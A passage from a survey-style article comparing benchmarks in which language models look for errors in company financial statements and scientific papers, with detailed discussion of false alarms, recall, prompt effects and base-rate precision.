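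The conditions of the test probably lowered some scores. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 512 tokens and told the models to give no explanation, so a model could not write out the steps of a long calculation. Qwen3-32B scored zero on two of the tasks. Fin-o1-14B did not answer in the required format in 71% of the recalculation cases, though it rarely made arithmetic mistakes. Its score of 14% may therefore reflect the format more than its ability to calculate. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, and GPT-4o was the only proprietary one.

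The committee's rules had found every error in this benchmark at very little cost, so a language model that found them all would add nothing for companies that already run the rules. The benchmark is more useful as a test of whether models can follow the logic of a filing, which they would also have to do to find errors that no rule covers.

### Statements checked against transactions

The tests above gave models only the filing or report. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also gave them a list of the transactions behind each financial statement. The study used 371 statements from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Real transaction records are confidential, so the researchers had GPT-4 write synthetic ones. GPT-4 also inserted four kinds of error into the statements: a missing row, a redundant row,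 a wrong number, and an item in the wrong category.

The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both from 2023 or earlier and now far out of date. Each model had to decide whether a statement was correct, name the type of error, locate it, explain how to fix it, cite the relevant accounting standard and produce a corrected table. The results for statements with a single error were very uneven:

| Step | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
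|---|---|---|
| Recognizes that the statement is wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Names the type of error | 76% | 90% |
| Locates the wrong entry | 42% | 74% |
| Cites the right standard first | 14% | 26% |
| Completes every step | 2.5% | 4.1% |

Both models also accepted every correct statement, and the team concluded that language models are safe to use for a first check. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-3.5 recognized every faulty statement, but in more than half of them it could not locate the wrong entry, so it may have relied on a clue other than the error, such as something in the synthetic records. Real ledgers are also much larger and messier than a list that GPT-4 wrote for one table. The 4.1% result, on the other hand, may understate what models can do, because a model failed the whole audit if it cited the wrong standard, even if it had found and corrected the error.

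### Comparing the benchmarks

*SEC-FinTables* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest collection, with 103,395 tables, some as published and some with planted errors. The collection focuses on logical conflicts, such as totals that don't match their components, and marks the cells involved. Ke and colleagues divided the search into smaller tasks to see where models fail, and concluded that current models, both proprietary and open, are only partly competent at finding these inconsistencies.

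| Benchmark | Errors | What the model receives | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIND | 375, planted by experts | A whole document, up to a length limit | 76% recall (GPT-5.5) |
| FIND's additional reports | 45 natural errors found by analysts | Long sections or whole reports | 11% recall (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| FinED-Bench | 4,123, planted by GPT-4o and checked by experts | A short document | 48% F1 (GPT-4o) |
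| FINAUDITING | 1,102 cases from natural errors found by rules | Part of an XBRL filing | 12%, 92% and 14% on the three tasks |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 1,855 faulty statements, planted by GPT-4 | One statement and synthetic transactions | 4.1% of full audits, for single errors (GPT-4) |
| SEC-FinTables | Planted errors in a set of 103,395 tables | Tables | "Partial competence" |

Each benchmark gives credit for something different, so the percentages don't rank the benchmarks by difficulty. FIND gives a model credit for mentioning the planted error anywhere on its list, FinED-Bench also deducts points for false flags, and the audit benchmark requires a corrected table. The models also differ in age. GPT-5.5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-5 on FIND, and both are much newer than GPT-4o, so the low scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4 are weak evidence of how well a current model would do on the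 same documents.

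## Why models flag correct accounts as wrong

A checker that finds most of the errors in company accounts is still useless if it flags correct accounts just as often. The FIND scores don't account for this, because false flags carry no penalty. On a separate set of research papers, Lovering and colleagues judged only 136 of GPT-5's 196 flags to be legitimate. In *SciReview*, a 2026 benchmark with errors planted in research texts, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, but its score fell to 10% when a single false flag disqualified a run.

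Panda's FINVERBENCH, from May 2026, includes 43 clean sets of accounts, and most of the language models tested flagged nearly all of them.

### Forty-three clean sets of accounts

Panda took figures from the annual reports of 43 S&P 500 companies, mostly for fiscal years 2024 to 2026. A program laid them out as a short balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement, with 37 items per company on average. It then made altered versions by changing one number at a time, typically by 0.5% to 20%. A change might break a sum within a statement, a link between two statements or a comparison with the previous year.

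Panda compared language models on the 43 clean sets and 62 altered ones. Each model had to decide whether a set contained an error. Most runs took place in March 2026, and the three GPT-5 models ran in May.

| Checker | Planted errors found | Clean accounts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% | 59% |
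| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| Panda's 15 rules, without a language model | 52% | 0% | 71% |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the clean accounts, and seven of those nine flagged every account they were given. These seven caught every planted error, as would a program that flagged every account without reading it. Their accuracy was 59% because 62 of the 105 accounts had a planted error.

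Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, made no mistakes, while Anthropic's newer Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 flagged every set. So did GPT-5.5, which has the highest recall of the models tested on FIND. So a model that is newer or finds more errors elsewhere does not necessarily raise fewer false alarms. The settings may explain part of the difference between the Claude models, because Panda ran the two newer ones through a command-line tool with its default options.

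### The missing $16.8 billion

GPT-4.1 wrongly reported an error in Cisco's accounts. It added up the company's cash, receivables and inventory and got $18.2 billion, but the accounts gave total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion consisted of current assets that Panda's short format left out, such as prepaid expenses.

GPT-4.1 did the arithmetic correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. When a total does not match the items above it, either a number is wrong or the list is incomplete, and the model did not account for the second possibility. A calculator would not have helped, because it would only have confirmed the mismatch.

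Panda examined GPT-4.1's explanations for all 41 of its false alarms and concluded that 39 described real but harmless gaps. Most concerned operating income, net income or retained earnings. The model accepted only the accounts of UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose visible items happened to add up approximately. Its response on Berkshire described the accounts as consistent at the level of detail given, a qualification that appeared in none of the 41 false alarms.

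A few of these cases are less clear. For Amazon, GPT-4.1 subtracted tax from pre-tax income and got $60.9 billion, but the accounts showed net income of $77.7 billion, a gap that is coincidentally also $16.8 billion. Panda attributes the gap to other items, such as Amazon's share of the profits of companies it partly owns. That would be very large for such items, so the program may have extracted the wrong pre-tax figure. If so, GPT-4.1 correctly found an error in the accounts it received, although Amazon's published accounts did not contain it. Panda also says five false alarms concerned the balance sheet equation, but does not explain how this could happen when all the clean accounts satisfied that equation.

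Models also handle missing information badly in other tasks. *RealFin* (2026) removed a necessary condition from finance questions, so that no specific answer followed. Models often chose an answer anyway, in effect assuming the missing information.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models recognize fabricated references in scientific papers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could look references up in databases, its false positive rate rose from 13% to 43%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search returned no match, even though every database lacks some real papers.

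Marking the gaps might help. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models are poor at noticing missing content but do much better when a placeholder shows where something is missing. In Cisco's accounts, a line for "other current assets, not shown" might have prevented the false alarm, but Panda did not test this.

### How much the prompt explains

Panda's prompt may have encouraged the mistake. It included a checklist of 15 questions for the models to answer. One was whether cash, receivables and inventory equal total current assets, which they don't for Cisco. Another was whether current assets plus property and equipment equal total assets, which they don't for any company with goodwill or long-term investments. The prompt also included an instruction to flag only numbers that clearly don't add up, which is true of Cisco's numbers as shown.

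A long checklist also makes a false alarm more likely. If correct accounts had a 5% chance of failing each of 15 independent checks, they would have a 54% chance of failing at least one. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that judge whether news is fake. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, run more checks, and a single failed check tends to decide the verdict.

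But Sonnet 4 received the same checklist and raised no false alarms, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. MiniMax M2.5 still flagged everything when Panda used prompts without the checklist. This result is weak evidence, because in the main test 73 of MiniMax's 108 answers were not in the requested format, and Panda's program had to infer the verdicts from keywords. Panda also wrote a prompt warning that a subtotal may include items not shown, but reported no results for it.

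Research on code review gives stronger evidence that prompts matter. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave models short programs and asked whether each one met its written requirements. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o (2024) rejected 26% of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% when it had to explain and fix any fault. (The paper calls these rejections false negatives, but they are false positives in the sense used here.) With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 77 more correct programs than with the shortest, but caught only four more faulty ones. The models received each program in full, so missing items can't explain these rejections.

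Suggesting how many errors to expect can also lead a model to report more of them. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes a proofreading example in which GPT-4o reported one error in a passage when the prompt gave no number, and exactly six when the prompt suggested six. It reached six by flagging trivial matters such as the spacing before a period. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, reported only two errors in a passage when the prompt suggested five.

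Other studies show that longer prompts and more reasoning do not always increase false alarms:

- In Jin and Chen's study, asking for an explanation slightly reduced the share of correct programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected, from 26% to 23%. For a small Mistral model, the share fell from 36% to 31%, but it accepted more faulty programs. Both models became stricter when they also had to propose a fix.
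- In He and colleagues' tests on Chinese financial documents, turning on Qwen3-14B's reasoning mode raised its precision on reasoning errors from 16% to 41%. Its recall also rose, from 17% to 23%.
- Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FinRule-Bench*, asked models whether real financial statements complied with one stated rule. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered accuracy on arithmetic rules from 92% to 66%, but raised it from 60% to 98% on rules that apply only under certain conditions. Accuracy counts missed errors as well as false alarms, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old.
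- On medical notes, GPT-4.1 often flagged correct sentences when the prompt contained no examples. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), ten examples chosen without regard to the note reduced the false positive rate only modestly. Examples retrieved to match the note worked better.
- *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found no evidence that a change of wording mattered for two small open-weight models checking whether contract or policy clauses were still current. They raised false alarms on 23% to 48% of correct answers across the conditions. The test covered only nine clauses, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

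The choice of model can matter as much as the prompt. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) reports that a version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 47% of correct database queries as defective, while OpenAI's o3-mini flagged none. With only 15 queries, the differences were not statistically significant. In the larger study of references, Kim and colleagues tried four prompts on four models. The prompt's wording changed a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly changed the models' ranking. Panda's 95% to 100% rates may therefore depend heavily on the checklist and might be much lower with a different prompt.

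### Decimals that gave errors away

Sonnet 4's perfect recall came partly from a flaw in the test. Large companies usually report in whole thousands or millions, but Panda's program did not round the numbers it changed. For example, increasing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a table of whole millions. Sonnet 4 sometimes cited these decimals as evidence of an error. In other cases it did a real check, such as comparing net income on two statements.

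Panda then rounded the planted figures and ran Sonnet 4 again. Sonnet 4 found 49 of the 62 errors, or 79%. It again flagged none of the 43 clean accounts, but these were the same accounts as before, so the repeat adds little evidence. Qwen 3's recall fell from 94% to 84%, and Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at 66%. Panda did not publish rounded results for the other models, so their recall in the table may be too high.

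Some of the 13 errors that Sonnet 4 missed may be impossible to find. Suppose a tester increases Cisco's inventory by 5% and rounds the result. The visible current assets were already $16.8 billion short of the total, and the change makes that gap slightly smaller. Without a list of the other current assets, even an expert accountant probably could not tell that the inventory figure was wrong. The missing items that cause false alarms can also hide real errors. Panda excluded errors in numbers that the accounts did not show, but kept errors in visible numbers even if they created no visible conflict.

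### Why more rules did not help

Missing items cause the same problem for Panda's rule-based checker. With 15 rules, it found about half of the planted errors and raised no false alarms, but with 30 rules it flagged everything, much as GPT-5.5 did. Some of the extra rules treated a partial list of items as complete, as GPT-4.1 did with Cisco.

The 15 rules caught all the errors that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of errors in sums within a statement and 14% of errors in comparisons between years. The program was still more accurate on the shared test than every language model except Sonnet 4.

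The program had a false positive rate of zero, but it might raise false alarms on filings outside the 43 clean sets of accounts, because Panda chose rules that already held in those sets. If a company did not report its total liabilities, the program also calculated them as assets minus equity, which guaranteed that the balance sheet would balance.

A language model could be more useful than a fixed list of rules if it could tell when an extra rule applies. An accountant would compare capital expenditure with total investing cash flow only for a company with no other investing activity. Sonnet 4's result suggests a model can make at least some of these judgments. But the evidence comes from one researcher, 43 clean sets of accounts and mainly one prompt.

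### What a flag is worth

Sonnet 4 flagged none of the 43 clean accounts, but its true false positive rate may be higher than zero. Panda gives 8.2% as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. A checker with that rate would still have about a 1 in 40 chance of flagging none of the 43. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 380 clean accounts without a false alarm.

Even a rate of 8.2% can make most flags false, because correct filings usually far outnumber faulty ones. Suppose 5% of filings contain an error of the kind Panda planted, and Sonnet 4 checks 1,000 filings:

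1. Fifty filings contain an error. With a recall of 79%, Sonnet 4 flags about 40 of them and misses about 10.
2. The other 950 are correct. With a false positive rate of 8.2%, it flags about 78 of them.
3. Of the roughly 117 flags, 78 are false, or about two in three.
4. Of the roughly 883 filings without a flag, about 10 contain an error, or 1.2%.

In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, precision is br / (br + (1 − b)f). The chance that an unflagged filing contains an error is b(1 − r) / (b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)). The next table applies these formulas to other checkers, again for 1,000 filings and a base rate of 5%.

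| Checker | Real errors flagged | Correct filings flagged | Precision | Chance that an unflagged filing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, if its false positive rate is 8.2% | 40 | 78 | 34% | 1.2% |
| Sonnet 4, if its false positive rate is 1% | 40 | 10 | 81% | 1.1% |
| Panda's 15 rules, if they raise no false alarms | 26 | 0 | 100% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 | 199 | 11% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 950 | 5% | No filings left unflagged |

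Reducing Sonnet 4's false positive rate from 8.2% to 1% would save reviewers a lot of work but would hardly change how much they could trust an unflagged filing. That trust depends mainly on recall, which is uncertain. Finding 49 of 62 errors is consistent with a true recall of about 67% to 87%, which would mean that between 0.7% and 1.9% of unflagged filings contain an error.

The 5% base rate is an assumption. At a base rate of 1%, Sonnet 4's precision would be 9%, and an unflagged filing would have a 0.2% chance of being wrong. At 20%, precision would be 71% and that chance would be 5.4%. These figures apply only to errors like the planted ones. A filing that includes a made-up sale on credit, for example, could easily pass the check.

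### False alarms where errors are rare

Tests on hospital records confirm that precision can be very low when real errors are rare. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on finding naturally occurring errors in 1,000 radiology reports. With a single prompt, o3 flagged 192 reports, but doctors confirmed errors in only 12 of them (6.3%). Some false alarms occurred because the model compared dates and other details in a report's header with the main text.

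The team then divided the work into three steps. A smaller model removed headers and other irrelevant text, o3 listed possible errors, and o3 reviewed that list in a separate prompt to remove false alarms. This reduced the flagged reports to 88, of which 14 contained real errors, so precision rose to 15.9% without losing any confirmed errors. At an assumed $3 per report reviewed by a doctor, the total cost fell from $586 to $270. The doctors examined only flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors all three versions missed.

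Precision can be much higher on real records. Shen et al. (2026) report that DeepSeek-R1 found 117 real errors in emergency radiology reports and that 56.5% of its flags were correct. Precision may have been higher because the reports contained more errors, or because the researchers counted a wider range of faults as errors.

Combining rules with a language model also reduced false alarms in the study of references. Kim and colleagues first ran a rule-based program, then sent a model only the references the program could not settle. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the combination found 99% of the fabricated references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. If 2% of references were fabricated, about 35% of its flags would be correct, compared with 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The researchers developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper bound.

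A model's false positive rate can also change after a test. On the same references, Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. The researchers accessed the model through an outside service and attribute such differences to changes in these services. If Sonnet 4's assumed rate of 8.2% also doubled, its precision in the example with 1,000 filings would fall from 34% to 20%.

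## How well language models find errors in scientific papers

Statcheck and GRIM can't detect a faulty proof or a table that contradicts the text. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for mistakes of this kind in 2,500 published AI papers: 1,600 from the ICLR conference, 500 from the NeurIPS conference and 400 from the journal TMLR. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

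### A checker with two passes

The checker works in steps:

1. GPT-5 reads the paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. Its instructions exclude matters of opinion, such as novelty and writing style.
2. In a second pass, GPT-5 checks each item on the list and removes those it considers false. It marks an item as potentially substantive if the mistake could change a result or seriously confuse a reader.
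3. A smaller model sorts the remaining flags into categories, and GPT-5 suggests corrections.

The checker flagged a robotics paper that gave the number of optimization steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. It also flagged a paper that gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs, when the real number is about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the dataset's real size must have come from GPT-5's training data.

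Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 flags on 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. In the FIND study, GPT-5's flags on research papers had a precision of 69%. The second pass may explain the difference, but the two studies used different papers and graders. Some false alarms came from converting PDFs to text. In one case, the conversion lost a square root sign, so a correct formula looked wrong.

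To measure recall, the team planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found an average of 60% of them over three runs. If both rates applied to all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes, and the checker would correctly flag 3.9 of them.

That estimate is rough, because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the precision sample was not typical. All 60 papers in the sample had at least one potentially substantive flag, compared with about 27% of the 2,500. Precision could be higher or lower in the rest. The graders were also the study's authors, who had an interest in a good result and might have given the checker the benefit of the doubt. But they rejected 53 flags and disagreed with the checker about whether 38 of the 263 confirmed mistakes were substantive.

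Most of the flags were not about reported numbers. Mathematical formulas and derivations accounted for 54%, and explanations or definitions in the text for 31%. Only 9%, or about 43 flags per 100 papers, concerned tables and figures. Some flags in the other categories also involved numbers, such as the one on the size of the dataset.

(The study contains a small natural error of its own. According to the abstract, the checker can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identifies. In fact, it proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 were correct. That is 75.8% of the proposed fixes but only 65.4% of the mistakes.)

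### A rising number of flags

The average number of flags per paper rose at all three venues, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR, and from 5.0 in 2022–2023 to 5.5 in 2025 at TMLR. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the number of errors in leading AI papers has grown steadily.

Longer papers are one possible explanation, since they have more room for mistakes. NeurIPS also began requiring appendices in the main file only in 2024–2025, so some older files are shorter for that reason alone. When the team reran the checker on just the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, both the number of flags and the share of papers with a potentially substantive flag still rose, so longer appendices can't be the whole explanation there. The team did not report the same test for ICLR or TMLR. Ten pages from 2025 may also contain more formulas and results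 than ten pages from 2021, in which case the error rate per formula might not have changed.

Another possibility is that false alarms became more common, but the precision sample of 60 papers is too small to give a reliable figure for each year. At a precision of 83.2%, the 3.8 flags per NeurIPS paper in 2021 would include about 3.2 real mistakes. If papers in 2025 had the same number of real mistakes, precision would have had to fall to 54% to produce that year's 5.9 flags per paper. Such a large fall seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the increase.

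The number of mistakes per paper has probably risen, at least at NeurIPS, but this is weak evidence that AI researchers have become more careless.

Similar counts for other fields are hard to find. Bianchi and colleagues mention a project by Ali and Mirza that used language models to look for mathematical errors in 120 neurosurgery papers, but they cite it as a manuscript in preparation and give no results. The Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort inspired by the missing zero in the black-plastic study, aims to learn how many errors language models can detect and how serious those errors are. On its website, the project asks volunteers to try models on withdrawn papers and experts to check the possible errors the models flag, but it gives no totals.

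### Errors that authors admitted

Results were much worse on SPOT, a benchmark of errors that researchers have admitted in their own papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 91 such errors from 83 papers. Fifty-nine of the errors led to published corrections and 32 to retractions. OpenAI's o3 was the best of ten models in May 2025, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%.

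The low recall is partly due to the types of error in SPOT. It has 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated images, 18 inconsistencies in data, four errors in statistical reporting and five errors of other kinds. Over four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors at least once, but none of the duplicated images. Only 22 of the 91 errors concerned reported data or statistics, so the 21.1% recall is weak evidence of how well o3 checked numbers.

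The low precision depends heavily on the scoring. Son and colleagues counted a flag as correct only if it matched one of the 91 known errors. o3's scores imply that it raised about 315 flags, or just under four per paper. Even if those flags had included all 91 known errors, its precision would have been only 29%. Bianchi and colleagues counted a flag as correct if it identified any real mistake, so their 83.2% and SPOT's 6.1% measure different things.

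Son and colleagues defend their scoring with two case studies, in which experts examined the flags that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised on one mathematics paper and one materials science paper. Only one unmatched flag appeared to identify a real error. Gemini had flagged a surface area given in square centimeters per gram instead of square meters per gram, which made it 10,000 times too small. The case studies suggest that most unmatched flags were false, but two papers are too few to establish a rate for all 83.

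In one of the false flags, o3 misread correct numbers in a materials science paper. The paper gave the best concentration of an acid as 0.006 to 0.016 moles per liter, which described the final mixture. Its recipes used acid at 0.2 moles per liter, which described the acid before it was added. Diluting the acid to between 12 and 33 times its volume would reconcile the two figures, but the paper did not write out this calculation, and o3 did not do it and flagged the figures as contradictory.

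### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Newer systems have done much better on SPOT's equation and proof errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 29 of these errors, from 26 mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) with a single reading of each paper. The Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model in several coordinated steps, found 26 (89.7%).

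The tool divides a paper into sections by theme and assigns more computing time to the difficult ones. Separate agents then check each section, with the full paper available for reference. A final agent combines their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web for signs that a cited paper or theorem does not exist.

Simply running a model many times would be less efficient. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, each run produces ten flags and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. Ten runs would give a reader about 100 flags to check and, if the runs were independent, would still have a 35% chance of missing the error.

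The comparison with earlier models is less convincing. Jayaram and colleagues list 21.1% as the previous best result on these proof errors, but that was o3's recall on all of SPOT, including the duplicated images. They also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, and they acknowledge that this prevents a direct comparison. The comparison between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the tool is fairer because both were tested on the same errors with the same grader. But the test did not measure precision, and it included no errors in reported data.

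### Errors that undermine a claim

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark, with 713 planted errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were used to alter papers accepted at ICML, another AI conference, so that a central claim no longer held. The tested models had to quote the passages most likely to contain a serious error, starting with the most likely. GPT-5 did best, with the error among its first three passages in 19.2% of cases and among its first ten in 39.1%.

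The checker that found 60% of the errors planted by Bianchi and colleagues also used GPT-5. Its score was probably higher because the errors were easier. They included miscalculations, incorrect citations and typos in formulas, while Xi and colleagues filtered out trivial changes. The limit on the number of passages may also have lowered the FLAWS scores. Published AI papers often contain errors of their own, and a model that listed several of those first would have had fewer passages left for the planted one. The checker's second pass can't explain the difference, because it only removes flags and so can't increase recall.

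FLAWS does not separate numerical errors from other flaws, so its 39.1% is not an estimate of how many wrong figures GPT-5 would find.

### Numerical errors compared with mathematical ones

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. Their benchmark separates numerical errors from mathematical ones. The numerical errors ranged from a figure that differed slightly between the abstract and the main text to percentages that added up to more than 100%. The mathematical errors included flipped signs and equations with impossible units.

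The table shows the percentage of each kind of error that several systems found in the astrophysics papers. The short prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the long prompt was 978 lines of detailed instructions.

| System | Numerical errors | Mathematical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 13.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 57.8 | 45.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 55.8 | 32.5 |
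| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 79.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 80.0 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 79.5 | 75.6 |
| Skepthical | 80.0 | 73.8 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 91.1 | 71.4 |

Every system in the table found a larger share of the numerical errors, although some differences are small. Skepthical, a reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues developed, combines several models with programs that check calculations. Claude Code, a programming agent running Opus 4.7, wrote and ran its own checks in Python, which probably explains why it found more numerical errors than Opus 4.7 alone.

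The gap between the two kinds of error does not always appear. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 91.1% of each kind. In the study by Bianchi and colleagues, the checker found 66.7% of planted errors in formulas and 61.9% of those in tables and figures, but there were only 90 errors in total, so that difference could easily be chance.

The prompt greatly affected the results of two of the three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 13.3% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers when asked for a referee report and 57.8% when given detailed instructions, while GPT-5.5 did about equally well with both prompts. A model may therefore write a sensible review without checking the figures.

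*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026) tested Gemini and GPT models on cancer treatment guidelines. When explicitly asked to audit the guidelines, the models identified a median of 16.5 formal errors per document and flagged content problems that human reviewers had missed, such as invalid scoring formulas. But they tended to copy existing errors when asked to update the guidelines. In one case they reproduced an invalid clinical trial number, NCT0308190, which is one digit short.

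Zubeldia and colleagues also tested the systems on unaltered copies of the papers and report false positive rates below 10% for most systems. Because unaltered papers can contain errors of their own, the study used language models and programs to judge which flags were false, counting only clear claims of error and leaving out tentative ones. FINVERBENCH counted any flag on a clean set of company accounts as a false alarm, so its rates are not comparable with these. Skepthical's own mathematics module also judged the mathematical flags from every system, including Skepthical, which may have worked in Skepthical's favor.

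### Errors of omission

Some errors consist of missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting important details. The models had found an earlier set too easily, so Litvak made these harder. They covered research design and unsupported conclusions as well as statistics.

GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors in June 2026. It made 512 comments, and nobody checked whether the others were correct, so its precision is unknown. All the systems together found 93 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reviewer would ask whether they had left out unfavorable results, but none of the systems did.

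A system that only compares the numbers in a paper can't find this kind of problem, because the remaining numbers may all be correct. Litvak did not check all 100 planted errors by hand, so a few may not be valid.

The same uncertainty affects a larger test, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026). According to Litvak, the best system it tested found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight fields. The researchers audited a sample of the planted errors and found that only 82.5% were valid. If the sample is typical, a system that flagged only real errors could not have scored much above 82.5%.

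### Why the scores differ

| Test | Errors | What counts as finding one | Best recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT | 91 natural errors that authors admitted | The location and description match | 21.1% (o3, 2025) |
| SPOT's proof errors, tested by Jayaram and colleagues | 29 natural errors | An equivalent description | 89.7% (Paper Assistant Tool with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| FLAWS | 713 planted errors that undermine a claim | One of ten quoted passages contains the error | 39.1% (GPT-5, 2025) |
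| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted errors of mixed difficulty | A person finds the error in the checker's report | 60% (GPT-5, 2025) |
| Litvak | 100 planted errors, including omissions | A language model matches a comment to the error | 71% (GPT-5.5, 2026) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, numerical errors only | 90 planted errors | A panel of language models matches the review to the error | 91.1% in each field (Claude Code in astrophysics; Skepthical and GPT-5.5 in machine learning, 2026) |

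Scores were higher in 2026 than in 2025, but the tests changed along with the models. The increase from 21.1% to 89.7% on SPOT, for instance, reflects a newer model, repeated checking, a more lenient grader and an easier mix of errors. Models of similar age can also differ widely. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of all planted errors in the astrophysics papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

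For numerical errors, the 91.1% result is the most relevant and the most recent. It is based on only 45 errors in each field, 15 at each of three levels of severity, all planted by language models. Natural errors may be subtler, and authors remove many of the obvious ones before publication.

### Trials at conferences and journals

Google has let authors use the Paper Assistant Tool before submitting papers to two conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning. In these trials, in late 2025 and early 2026, the tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers using an earlier model than the one in the SPOT test. Jayaram and colleagues received 124 survey responses from STOC authors and 733 from ICML authors. Among respondents, 11.6% at STOC and 35.4% at ICML said the tool had found a substantial gap in their theoretical results. One author described a simple but critical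 bug that had gone unnoticed for months and required seven or eight pages of changes.

These percentages probably overstate how often the tool finds serious errors, because authors who received useful comments may have been more likely to respond. The survey also suggests that false flags were common. Only 55.8% of the STOC respondents and 64.8% of the ICML respondents considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual. Even so, more than 90% of each group said they would use the tool again.

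Another AI conference, AAAI, added an AI review to 22,977 papers for its 2026 meeting. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) gives results from a survey of the conference's reviewers and chairs. About 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. These are opinions about whole reviews, so they don't measure the share of errors the AI found, but they suggest that people and AI notice different problems.

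Journals are beginning similar trials. TMLR announced an advisory AI review of whether papers are sound, which Udell expected to start in August 2026. According to Litvak, the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society are adding assessments from Refine.ink, a commercial tool, to their submission process. Refine.ink found 57 of Litvak's 100 planted errors at about $50 per paper, while GPT-5.5 found 71 at about 30 cents per paper. But Refine.ink was among the best at finding statistical errors and internal inconsistencies, and it caught some errors that GPT-5.5 missed.

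Journal rules often prevent individual reviewers from running such checks. In a survey of journal policies from August 2026, Udell found that several mathematics and operations research journals prohibit reviewers from giving any confidential manuscript text to an AI system. Others allow only systems that do not keep the manuscript or train on it. Authors can check their own papers before submission without breaking these rules, and a journal can run one approved checker on every paper it receives.

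## Checking figures with code and against source records

Claude Opus 4.7 found more of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers when it could write and run its own Python programs. Using code for arithmetic is part of a broader approach in which a language model reads the document and labels each figure, ordinary code does the calculations, and a program or a person looks up each figure in its source record.

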